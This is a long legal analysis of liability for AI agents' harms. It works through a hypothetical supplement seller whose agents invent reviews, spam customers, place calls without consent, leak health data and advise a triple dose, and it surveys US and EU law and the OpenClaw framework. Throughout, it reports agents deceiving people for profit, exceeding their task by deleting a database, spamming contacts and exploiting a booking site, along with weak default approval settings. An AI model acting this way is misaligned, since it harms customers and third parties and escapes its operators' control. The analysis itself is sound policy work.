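Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act probably doesn't protect the model provider. It defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, and the model wrote the reviews and the dosage advice. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses protection for content it helps make unlawful. During oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated text, but his remark isn't binding.

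Providers could argue that a model only rearranges what others have written and responds to what the user typed. This argument has some force when a user pastes in a false accusation and asks for a summary, but very little when the model invents a customer. A mother sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her teenage son's suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on free speech grounds, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed.

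### Contracts that push the loss back

Even a provider that has to pay a victim can try to recover the money from the operator, and the large providers' standard terms support this. Their usage policies ban fraud, spam and deception, so an operator whose agents write fake reviews is usually in breach of contract and may lose its account. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms made the customer responsible for deciding whether outputs suited its purpose and whether a human should review them. OpenAI's business terms have required customers to indemnify the company (cover its losses) for third-party claims arising from applications they build on its service. Both companies limit what they owe a customer, typically to the fees paid over the previous year.

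An owner may also misread which rules apply to her. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy required extra safeguards, including review by a qualified professional, when a business used the model for medical guidance. It exempted general wellness advice and gave sleep as an example. Dana, who sells a sleep supplement, might reasonably have thought she was exempt, but telling a customer how many pills are safe looks much more like medical guidance.

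Dana's customer can sue the provider even if Dana's company has agreed to indemnify it, and the indemnity is worth only what the company can pay. Suppose the provider pays the customer her full $200,000 and claims it back from Dana's bankrupt company, alongside the people who were called and the suppliers. If creditors receive 12.5 cents on the dollar, the provider would recover $25,000 and lose $175,000. Indemnities from thousands of one-person firms therefore protect a provider mainly against small claims.

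### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides duties between the *provider*, which develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses a system in its work. The same company can be both. Dana combined a model, a framework and her own instructions into a support agent for her shop, so her company is probably both. The company that sells her the model has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

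| Duty | Who has it | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Document the model and inform companies that build on it | Provider of a general-purpose model | Her model supplier |
| Assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents | Provider of one of the most capable models | Her model supplier, if it sells such a model |
| Make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | Provider of the system that talks to them | Probably Dana's company |
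| Disclose audio or video that imitates real people | Deployer | Dana's company, if the sales voice did this |
| Meet detailed safety rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | Mainly the provider of the system | Nobody, since a supplement shop is not high-risk |

The Act applies to Dana, although she is in the United States, because people in the EU use her agent. But it would do little to make her model supplier pay for the agents' acts. The supplier's duties concern documentation and large-scale risks, and it would not breach them merely because the agents produced 40 fake reviews or one wrong dose. The Act provides for fines, not compensation, so the hospitalized customer would have to rely on national law. European claims that treat the software as a defective product follow separate rules.

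### Should the provider pay?

Unlike a one-person operator, a provider controls how the model is trained, can spot misuse across many customers, and has money. Suppose a provider spends $3 million to stop its model from recommending more than the labelled dose, and 10,000 small shops use that model for customer support. That comes to $300 per shop, a tenth of what Dana would have paid a pharmacist to check her agent's answers for a year.

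However, the provider sells a tool that almost everyone uses lawfully, and it usually has no idea that a particular email lacks a working opt-out. It can't tell whether people on a calling list have consented, because the operator holds those records. If providers had to answer for everything, they would probably refuse many harmless requests, charge more, or closely read operators' conversations, including health questions from the operators' customers. Operators would also have less reason to be careful if they expected someone else to pay.

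These arguments lead to different answers for different acts. When the owner orders fake reviews, she has chosen to deceive people, and the provider is at most careless for not stopping her. When she asks only for sales and the model chooses deception, the provider is best placed to prevent it, since the same behaviour will appear in thousands of other shops. The owner is still at fault for leaving the agent unsupervised, but making only her pay gives the provider no reason to fix the model.

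The online essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes treating every action of a model as an action of whoever runs it, whether or not that party was at fault. This would include criminal law, and if an offence requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it. In the essay's examples, Anthropic would answer for Claude even when it runs on Google's computers, while a person who runs an open model at home would answer for that model. Dana's provider would be liable for everything her agents did, including the reviews and the calls, but Dana would be liable instead if she had downloaded an open model and run it herself.

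Readers of the essay objected that the law makes a farmer pay when his cattle wander into a neighbour's field but doesn't treat him as a trespasser. Others pointed out that individuals would set up a company to absorb the liability, and one doubted that anyone can build a model that users cannot coerce into breaking the law. The criminal part of the proposal is hard to defend, for the same reason that a court should not convict Dana based on her agent's plan. Another reader gave a good argument for the civil part. Under negligence, a company that discovers a danger and releases the model anyway has created evidence against itself, so it may prefer not to look for dangers. No-fault liability removes that incentive, because the company pays whether it looked or not.

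Strict liability would still be a blunt rule for a model that answers billions of questions and gets a small share wrong. A court could get much of the same benefit by treating failure to test for known dangers as negligence, and by not holding thorough testing and published results against a company.

### Law-following AI

A provider could also prevent many violations by building models that refuse to commit them. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes that developers design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws, even when the people they work for tell them not to. Under this proposal, the law would treat agents as having legal duties without giving them any rights. The paper's main concern is agents working for governments, where human officials who refuse illegal orders are an important safeguard that obedient machines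 would remove.

The idea has a parallel in agency law, where, as Riedl and Desai note, a principal's authority never overrides the law, so a human employee told to write fake reviews is expected to refuse. They describe companies already training models to refuse, first with examples of preferred answers and then by scoring the model's responses and discouraging the bad ones. They also thought it increasingly unlikely that an agent with an innocent goal would adopt a plan that openly harms others. Andon Labs' 2026 tests suggest otherwise, because the models that deceived people in them had only a profit target.

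Legal training would have helped with only some of Dana's problems. Inventing customers is illegal in every country where she sells, so a law-following model should have refused to write the reviews. It should also have refused to make the calls without a record of consent, or to send out the health answers without customers' agreement. Legal training would not have prevented the triple-dose advice, which was a mistake, or a broken opt-out link. Some laws are also too uncertain for any model to follow confidently. Judges disagree about how the TCPA applies to text messages, for example, so a texting agent would have to guess or take the strictest view everywhere.

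Riedl and Desai point out that a person who wants to break the law can, with the right hardware and skill, run a model that was never trained to refuse. Refusal would therefore most help owners like Dana, who wanted sales and did not want to break the law.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered both shielding AI developers and exposing them to more claims, but has done neither. Axios describes the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, as the main federal law specifically about AI so far.

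The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect a developer from civil claims when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, makes a mistake while using its AI to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a description of how the model works and where it fails, and it would lose protection if it acted recklessly. The bill has not become law, and it would not have covered Dana's provider because a supplement seller is not a licensed professional. The reasoning behind the bill also depends on a trained person using the model on the client's behalf, and Dana's shop had no such person.

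Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill in 2023 stating that Section 230 does not protect generative AI. That December, Senator Ted Cruz blocked Hawley's attempt to pass the bill without a full vote, and it expired with that Congress. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced a bill in 2025 that would make it easier to sue developers over defective AI products.

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising AI developers for unlawful acts that third parties commit with their models. Such a law could end state-law fines against a provider over Dana's reviews, but its effect on private injury claims would depend on its wording. Some states are moving the opposite way. Inside Privacy reports that the FTC cites Colorado's AI law as one that could make AI companies liable for discrimination that results from customers' use of their systems.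 The FTC has suggested that federal consumer law may override state laws that push companies to alter a model's answers without telling users.

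## Product liability claims over agents

The customer in hospital can sue the model provider for negligence, but she would have to prove that the provider was careless. She may not have to prove this in a product liability claim. Someone scalded by a kettle, for example, usually has to show only that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the burn. For her to bring such a claim over an agent, a court would have to accept that software is a product. EU legislation says it is, while American judges are still deciding the question case by case.

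### Three kinds of defect

American courts sort defects into three kinds, and many follow the definitions in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998).

A product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its intended design, such as a kettle that leaves the factory with a cracked handle. The maker is liable even if it took every possible care. Copies of software are identical, so this kind of defect is rare in an agent, but it can happen. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that faults in how it ran its models had made Claude's answers worse for several weeks, and that a few English replies had contained Thai characters. The model had not changed, but some servers were not running it as designed.

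A claimant might argue that every wrong answer, such as a recommendation to take a triple dose, is a manufacturing defect because nobody intended the model to give it. Judges will probably resist this argument because every copy of the model has the same tendency to make such mistakes, so the tendency is part of the design.

A *design defect* affects the whole product line. Under the Restatement, the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In some states, including California, the claimant can also win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. An alternative design is easy to describe for Dana's support agent, which she could have limited to quoting the label when customers asked about doses. It is harder to describe one for the provider's model, because nurses and pharmacists also use it and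 have good reasons to ask about doses above the label.

Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. Under this standard, an agent should check the limits on its task, disclose its uncertainty, confirm important steps with the user and keep logs that investigators can use. Dana's support agent would fail at least the first two requirements.

A *warning defect* is a missing or inadequate warning or instruction. Dana's customer never saw the provider's warnings about errors. Her bottle listed the dose, but the support agent contradicted it.

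### Whether software is a product in the United States

The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property sold for use or consumption, and includes things like electricity if people buy and use them similarly. Courts have generally refused to extend this to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what was safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that an algorithm New Jersey judges used to decide whether to release defendants before trial was not a product either.

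The mushroom case closely resembles the triple dose, since both involve wrong advice about what is safe to swallow. But the judges also accepted that navigation charts for pilots are products, and suggested that software that fails to do what its designers intended might be one too.

Judges have since disagreed about whether apps are products. A Florida trial judge held in 2022 that Lyft's app was one, in a case about a driver it had allegedly distracted. In 2023 a California state judge found Facebook more like a service. Later that year the federal judge overseeing lawsuits about teenagers' social-media addiction considered the platforms' features individually and found some enough like physical goods for product liability to apply.

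Judge Anne Conway took a similar approach to a chatbot on May 21, 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app, as opposed to the "ideas or expressions" in it. Garcia objected to what the characters said to her son, but she also alleged that the app did not check users' ages, offered no way to report a problem or block indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of those design choices. Conway also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which the First Amendment might have protected.

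Google was also a defendant, and Conway's ruling on it matters more to model providers. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product that became defective as a result. Conway let the claim against Google proceed because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the underlying model and helped to integrate it. Conway said it would not be enough that Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had published.

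The ruling decided only that the case could continue. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle it and similar cases in other states, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, treats the decision as part of a trend in which courts look at what software does and how its makers designed it. Goldman, a law professor, expects the ruling to encourage more lawsuits but thinks such early wins may offer "false hope" (*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). Other families, including the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025, have sued OpenAI, also alleging design defects and missing warnings.

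Dana's customer would have to frame her claim as Garcia did. If she complains about the sentence that told her a triple dose was safe, a court may treat it like the text of the mushroom book. Her claim would be stronger if she complained that the agent had no access to the label, no limit on medical questions and no way to pass her to a human. A judge could still object that the missing safeguards harmed her only through what the agent said. But an author can check a book's sentences before printing, whereas an agent answers one person's question and nobody sees the answer before that person does, so safeguards in the software are the only check.

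The claim against her model provider is weaker than the claim against Google. The provider supplied the model itself but did not help build the support agent, so she would have to prove that the model was defective on its own.

### Purely financial losses

Even if an agent is a product, American product liability law covers few of the losses that a one-person online business is likely to cause. Under the economic loss rule, a claimant generally can't recover in tort for a purely financial loss. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), turbines on four supertankers broke down, and the companies that had chartered the ships sued the manufacturer for repair costs and lost income. The Supreme Court rejected their claims, holding that when a product damages only itself, the buyer has to rely on the contract. That was a maritime case, but most states apply a similar rule.

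The reasoning is that a buyer can negotiate over the risk that a product disappoints, and that a maker liable to everyone who lost business could face unlimited claims. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court applied the concern about unlimited claims to negligence. It rejected claims by local businesses that lost customers when thousands of residents moved out during a gas leak, because the leak had not damaged the businesses' property.

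Product liability can cover financial losses caused by a physical injury. Dana's customer could claim her hospital bills and lost wages, but a buyer who paid $30 for the pills because of an invented review could not use product liability to get the money back.

### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the dispute over software by declaring AI systems to be products. A claimant could win against a developer in four ways:

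- the developer was careless in designing the system
- it was careless about instructions or warnings
- it made a specific promise about the system, and the system did not live up to it
- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, however careful the developer had been

To prove a defective design, a claimant would normally have to show that there was a reasonable alternative design, as under the Restatement. A court could infer a defect without proof of exactly what went wrong if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. The bill also counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, so a developer could not argue that it never designed a model's tendency to invent reviews.

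The bill would cover a much wider range of losses than existing law does, since it defines harm to include financial and reputational injury and some emotional distress. A buyer misled by Dana's reviews could therefore sue the provider.

The bill would favor operators, which it calls deployers. A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, and using a system as its developer intended is neither. If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge would have to dismiss the claim against a deployer that did neither. Dana's company would probably escape the federal claim, although she gave the agent no instructions about doses and never tested it. The customer could still try a negligence claim under state law, which the bill would override only where the two conflict. If the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's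 reach, as a foreign developer might be, Dana's company would have to answer the federal claim in its place.

Even this is somewhat uncertain, because the bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces or owns an AI system, including for their own commercial use. Taken literally, this definition covers Dana's company, which designed the support agent around somebody else's model. Another section protects a deployer that only owns or uses a licensed system, but a judge would have to decide whether assembling an agent counts as more than use.

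The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. On August 30, 2026, PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed it only as introduced. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it by then. It would apply to any lawsuit filed after it passed, even over earlier harm.

Two newer proposals concern agents specifically. Representative Lori Trahan drafted a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). None of Dana's agents hacked anything, so that bill would not affect her.

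### The EU's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and explicitly counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the EU market or put into service there after December 8, 2026. According to Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, it also covers cloud software and AI systems. This matters because Dana's model runs on the provider's computers. The directive excludes free and open-source software that isn't supplied commercially.

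A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect". Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it, how it is likely to interact with other products, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The claimant doesn't have to show a reasonable alternative design.

The directive covers only some losses, and only those of human beings, so a company cannot claim.

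| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death and physical injury | Purely financial loss |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Distress that falls short of that |
| Damage to property | Damage to the product itself, or to property used only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted personal data | Data used for work, and data that leaked but remain intact |

For instance, the coding agent at PocketOS deleted a database the company used for work. The company could not claim for this loss under these rules, but a person whose private photographs an agent deleted could. The 1985 rules also made claimants bear the first €500 of property damage. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that this deduction disappears.

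Product liability claims over wrong information remain difficult in Europe too. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that wrong health advice in a column did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so had a toxic skin reaction. The recitals of the new directive, which explain its purpose, also state that information is not a product.

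A provider would cite the horseradish case against Dana's customer, but it is a weaker objection here than in the United States. A newspaper only carries advice that a person wrote, whereas the support agent generated the advice itself, as it was designed to do. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), the directive's recital 13 expressly treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. It would make little sense for the directive to cover chatbots but exclude everything they tell people.

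### Evidence and shared liability

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but two articles of the directive make this easier. If she shows that her claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, while protecting trade secrets. In much of Europe, unlike in the United States, a party has had few ways to obtain the other side's documents.

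The court must presume that the product was defective if any one of the following is true:

- the defendant fails to hand over the evidence
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use

If the technology makes the defect or the causal link too difficult to prove, the claimant needs to show only that the defect or link was likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

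The duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If Dana never kept logs, she has nothing to hand over, and it is unclear whether that counts as a failure to disclose. An owner who deletes her records is unlikely to get much sympathy, though, and the customer could fall back on the rule about excessive difficulty. The customer also has her own copy of the chat, and telling her that three times the labelled dose is safe looks like an obvious malfunction.

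A manufacturer can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. It can normally also argue that the defect appeared only after it released the product, but not if the defect comes from software it still controls, including updates and missing security fixes. This exception would cover a model provider, which controls its model for as long as it sells access to it.

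If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect all of it from any of them. Suppose the court puts her damages at €200,000 and reduces them by a quarter because she ignored the label. She could collect the remaining €150,000 from the provider if its model was defective, even if the work of Dana's company was also defective and the company has no money. The provider could not reduce the sum by blaming Dana, and no contract term can limit what a liable company owes the victim. The companies may sue each other afterwards for a share.

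### National law and the withdrawn AI directive

A directive takes effect through national laws. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed theirs, that twelve other states had drafts, and that Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. According to Januschewsky, Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on October 8, and the law appeared in the official gazette on October 27. Austria's justice ministry published a draft, but as of December 4 the government had not put a bill to parliament.

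A country's delay in putting the directive into national law hurts claimants, because they cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. A customer in Vienna would have to rely on Austria's 1988 act, which judges must read in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allows, or sue the Austrian state for the delay.

National laws will also differ a little, although the directive aims for uniform rules. According to Reed Smith, Finland will not let manufacturers argue in their defence that the defect was undiscoverable, and the Finnish and Swedish drafts may make it easier for claimants to use the presumptions. Britain has left the EU and still uses its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers "goods or electricity", so it is unclear whether the Act applies to software delivered online.

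In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. That could have helped people whose losses fall outside product liability, such as victims of discrimination. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

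*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in the European Parliament in which Socialists and Greens were still asking for a new AI liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules, but the AI Act doesn't compensate victims. Van Sparrentak's charger is also a poor example, because the new product liability rules already cover products that injure people at home, and the gap is in financial and privacy losses.

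### Which of the five acts are covered

Of Dana's five problems, only the triple dose fits product liability well.

| What the agent did | Main loss | EU directive | US law now | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted 40 fake reviews | Money spent on the pills | No | No | Possibly |
| Sent 10,000 emails without an opt-out | Nuisance | No | No | Unlikely |
| Placed 200 calls without consent | Nuisance | No | No | Unlikely |
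| Sent health answers to an advertiser | Privacy | Only for diagnosed psychological harm | Unlikely | Possibly, for serious distress |
| Advised a triple dose | Physical injury | Probably | Depends on whether the agent is a product | Yes, if the claimant proves a defect |

Neither the directive nor current American product liability law lets a regulator fine the software's maker, so Dana's company remains liable for the penalties for the emails and reviews. The AI LEAD Act would let the US Attorney General seek civil penalties from developers and deployers, but only for breaches of the act's own rules. The directive doesn't affect claims under the GDPR, so people whose health answers leaked can still bring them.

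### Who the defendant would be

In the EU, Dana's company is probably a manufacturer. The directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and the directive applies once a business first uses the product in the EU. The company combined a model, a framework and its own instructions into a support agent, and used it to serve European customers. The company never sold the agent, but the definition of putting a product into service doesn't require a sale. It could still object that the agent runs on American servers, and no court has yet ruled on what it means to use software "in the Union" from abroad.

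Januschewsky, who builds software alone, interprets the rules more leniently for small firms. He thinks a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT does not become a manufacturer, and he doesn't count himself as one for tools that only he uses. The tax adviser's case is clear because she has developed nothing. His own tools are less clear, since the directive mentions development for one's own use, though a tool that has no contact with customers is unlikely to injure one. That last point doesn't apply to Dana's agent, which talks to the public.

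The manufacturer would normally be the company, not Dana, just as an engineer at a kettle factory is not the kettle's manufacturer. If she had traded in her own name, she would be the manufacturer. Her position would also be clearer if she packaged the support agent and sold it to other shops. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a firm that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries the agent causes, but not for lost money.

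The model provider could be liable as the maker of a component. The directive counts a digital service as part of a product if the product could not work without it, and Dana's agent could not answer anyone without the model. A component maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product, so the provider would again blame Dana for leaving out the label. That would be a good defence if the model had answered correctly from wrong information. Here the model confirmed the dose without any information about it, a fault the provider could have reduced in training.

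The outcome may depend on when Dana's agents went into service. If it was before December 9, 2026, the 1985 rules apply, and lawyers never agreed on whether those covered software. If she later switches to a new model, the customer could argue that the switch was a substantial modification that made the agent a new product.

In the United States, strict product liability applies to businesses that sell the product. Dana's company sells pills and uses an AI agent for customer support, so a judge may well decide that it never sold the agent. The customer could instead base her claim on the pill, which is clearly a product, and argue that the company's support agent undid the warning on the bottle. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), California's highest court held a drug maker liable after its sales campaign had weakened the printed warnings on an antibiotic. A support agent that tells a customer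 to ignore the label has much the same effect.

The argument about the pills works in Europe too, where courts judge a product partly by its instructions. If the customer asked about the dose before she bought the bottle, the advice was part of how the company presented its product. If she asked weeks later, the company can reply that the pills were not defective when it sold them. European law may also give her a defendant who is easier to collect from than an American firm with $40,000. When a manufacturer outside the EU has no importer or authorised representative there, the warehouse company that stores and ships its goods can be liable for them.

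### The operator's own claim against the provider

Dana may feel she is a victim too. She paid for a model that invented customers, and her company now faces claims of at least $100,000 over the calls alone. She cannot recover this through product liability, because in the United States it does not cover purely financial losses like hers, and in the EU companies cannot claim.

Dana's company still has a claim under its contract, but the usual cap on the provider's liability applies to that claim too. If Dana paid $6,000 in fees over the past year, $6,000 is probably the most she can recover, and she must first show that the provider broke a promise. Providers promise little about what their models will write, and their usage policies forbid the acts she would complain about. An English judge can strike down an unreasonable limit in a supplier's standard terms, but that would not normally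 help an American company.

Other businesses also leave such losses with the customer. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan does so when a customer's AI agent loses money.

The AI LEAD Act would improve Dana's position only slightly. It would ban developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers, and a deployer that had to pay in a developer's place could recover the money from the developer. Although the bill's headings mention harm to businesses, only individuals and attorneys general could sue, so her company would have no claim under the bill for its own losses.

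## When the framework developer answers

Dana's company paid nothing for the framework that runs its five agents, and the framework's developers have never heard of her. They are harder to sue than the model provider, although a framework has more control than a model over what an agent can do.

### What a framework adds to a model

A model takes in text and returns text. It cannot send an email by itself, and it keeps nothing from one request to the next. The framework gathers the operator's instructions, the recent conversation and a list of tools, and sends them to the model as one long text. The model's reply may include a request to use a tool, such as posting something on a website. The framework checks the request against the operator's permissions, carries it out and sends the result back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model returns a reply with no tool request.

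The framework also saves notes between sessions as the agent's memory and starts the agent at set times, so it can work while the owner sleeps. If the owner changes no settings, the defaults determine which tools the agent has and whether anyone must approve their use.

A court could find the framework's share of the fault by asking whether the software did what the model requested and the operator allowed.

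| What the agent did | The framework is at fault if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Posted 40 fake reviews | It posted them although Dana had required approval | The model invented them and Dana let it post |
| Sent 10,000 emails without an opt-out | Its email tool dropped the link from the template | The model or Dana left the link out |
| Placed 200 calls without consent | Its phone tool ignored her list of permitted numbers | Dana never made such a list |
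| Sent health answers to an advertiser | It opened a database that she had closed to the agent | Dana connected the two |
| Advised a triple dose | It cut the label from the text it sent to the model | Dana never supplied the label, and the model guessed |

Dana set no limits, so the framework could not have ignored any. Unless there is evidence in her logs of a fault like the dropped link, a claim against the developers has to be based on flaws in the framework's default settings.

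### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is the best-known open-source framework of this kind. Peter Steinberger created it, and it became public in November 2025. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) ranks it sixth among all GitHub projects by number of stars, which users give to projects they like. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February (Mijares Torres, 2026). A non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, develops the software. OpenClaw runs on the operator's own computer. Its agents can run commands there, read and write files, fetch web pages and send messages through services such as WhatsApp and Slack.

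Some of OpenClaw's defaults are cautious. On most chat services, a stranger who messages the agent gets a pairing code instead of an answer. But OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* explains that commands on the operator's own machine run without approval unless the operator changes the setting. The software blocks commands by default only in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the computer. OpenClaw's *Security* adds that an agent with the messaging tool can send messages to any conversation or service it is connected to.

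OpenClaw's maintainers defended the no-approval default in their May 2026 documentation as "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". The project's trust page that month stated that OpenClaw blocked any command not on an approved list. The two statements cannot both be right, and the error matters legally because a licence's warranty disclaimer is a weaker defence when a developer has made a false statement about safety.

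The maintainers' warnings are otherwise frank. They write that no setup is "perfectly secure" and advise owners to start with the least access that works. They designed OpenClaw for one trusted operator, and warn that when several untrusted people can message an agent, they can all use its powers. Dana's support agent has access to tools and any customer can message it, so it differs considerably from the use they intended.

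Owners have had trouble even with ordinary use. Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave OpenClaw access to his messages, and it sent more than 500 to him and his wife and spammed other contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). ForkLog reported that the agent nearly deleted the inbox of a Meta employee, who called it "a rookie mistake" when asked whether she had been testing its safety limits or had made an error. More than 1,800 installations leaked keys and other credentials, according to an automatically generated summary in the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026).

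The framework's share of the blame differs between these cases. An exposed installation results from settings that both the developer and the owner influence. In the Australian gym-booking case, Willison (2026) identifies the agent as OpenClaw running Claude Opus 4.6. The model found that the booking site let anyone cancel other people's reservations, and the framework only passed on the model's requests.

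### Obstacles to a claim

OpenClaw's *Credits* page says the software is under the MIT licence, a common open-source licence. Anyone may use, change or sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. The software comes "as is", with no warranty, and the authors accept no liability. According to Claw Times, when a user asked for a refund because the agent had made errors in financial documents, Steinberger offered to refund the full price of $0.

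The licence is a strong defence against Dana. Under American commercial law, a merchant who sells goods implicitly promises that they are of adequate quality, but nobody sold her anything, and the words "as is" would normally cancel the promise even if someone had. German lawyers generally treat a free licence much like a gift, so the developer is still liable for deliberate harm and gross negligence. A published, documented default does not fit either category very well.

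The customer in hospital never accepted the licence, so its disclaimer doesn't bind her. But it will be hard for her to show that the developers owed a duty of care to someone they had no dealings with. Under a long-standing American rule, a person who gives away an object they know is dangerous must warn the people who will use it. If courts extend that rule to software, the developers can reply that they gave pages of warnings and Dana ignored them. People who lost only money would rarely be able to establish a duty of care.

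English judges came close to deciding whether open-source developers owe duties to users in *Tulip Trading v van der Laan*. Tulip Trading said hackers had taken the keys to its bitcoin, worth about $4 billion, and wanted the network's developers to write a patch restoring its access. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2022. The Court of Appeal revived it a year later, holding that the developers might owe duties to owners because they controlled the code. The company dropped the case in 2024, before the question reached trial. The Court of Appeal's reasoning depended on developers controlling a shared network, whereas each OpenClaw owner runs a separate copy and can refuse updates.

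Developers in the United States also invoke free speech. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1996), a case about publishing encryption software, a federal judge held that source code is speech. Later courts have distinguished what code expresses from what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted the program's function. An injury claim over a default setting also concerns function, so a free speech defense would help a developer only a little. It would help much more against a law that banned publishing frameworks or articles on how to build them.

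### When developers become easier to reach

Payment removes several of these obstacles. A company that sells a framework, or runs it for customers on its own servers, has a contract with the operator and a commercial reason to take care. A host can also see complaints and switch off an account, which a volunteer who published a file cannot. The Federal Trade Commission Act covers companies that operate for profit and generally does not cover genuine non-profits. The FTC could therefore pursue a hosting company over a false safety claim, while the same claim by a foundation might fall to a state attorney general.

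Promoting software for unlawful use creates liability even if the software is free. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the companies gave away file-sharing software and made money from ads. The Supreme Court held that someone who distributes a tool while promoting its use for copyright infringement is liable for the infringement that follows. *Cox*, the 2026 copyright ruling that otherwise helped suppliers, left that rule in place. A developer who promoted a framework as a way to post fake customer reviews could face the same argument under consumer law.

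A developer who keeps a default after learning that it hurts people is also more exposed to liability. In 2016 the FTC settled with the router maker ASUS, which had shipped its routers with "admin" as both the username and the password and left customers' stored files open to strangers. The agency called the lax security unfair, and ASUS accepted outside audits for 20 years. OpenClaw's maintainers have a better defence than ASUS because they explain the setting and supply a command that checks for risky settings. But Kilo's *Exec Approvals* describes a safer choice, a product that uses OpenClaw's settings and blocks every command until the owner lists the permitted ones. A claimant could cite that product as a reasonable alternative design, though this would not help Dana's customer, since the support agent didn't need to run commands to give bad advice.

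### Add-on marketplaces

OpenClaw's users extend their agents with skills, which are mostly written instructions for tasks such as running an email campaign, and share them through a public registry called ClawHub. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) counted 33,399 skills there in March and 65,175 in June. About 85 per cent of those they could read contained signs of sensitive powers, such as network access or the use of passwords, while 78 per cent had no stars or comments.

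ClawHub displays the results of three automated scanners, which disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three judged. Xiong and Zhang had two people label 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner caught 61 per cent of the skills they labelled as deserving review, and the worst caught 22 per cent. The sample came from a pool of only 276 skills, so these rates may not hold for the whole registry, and "deserved review" is a much broader category than malicious.

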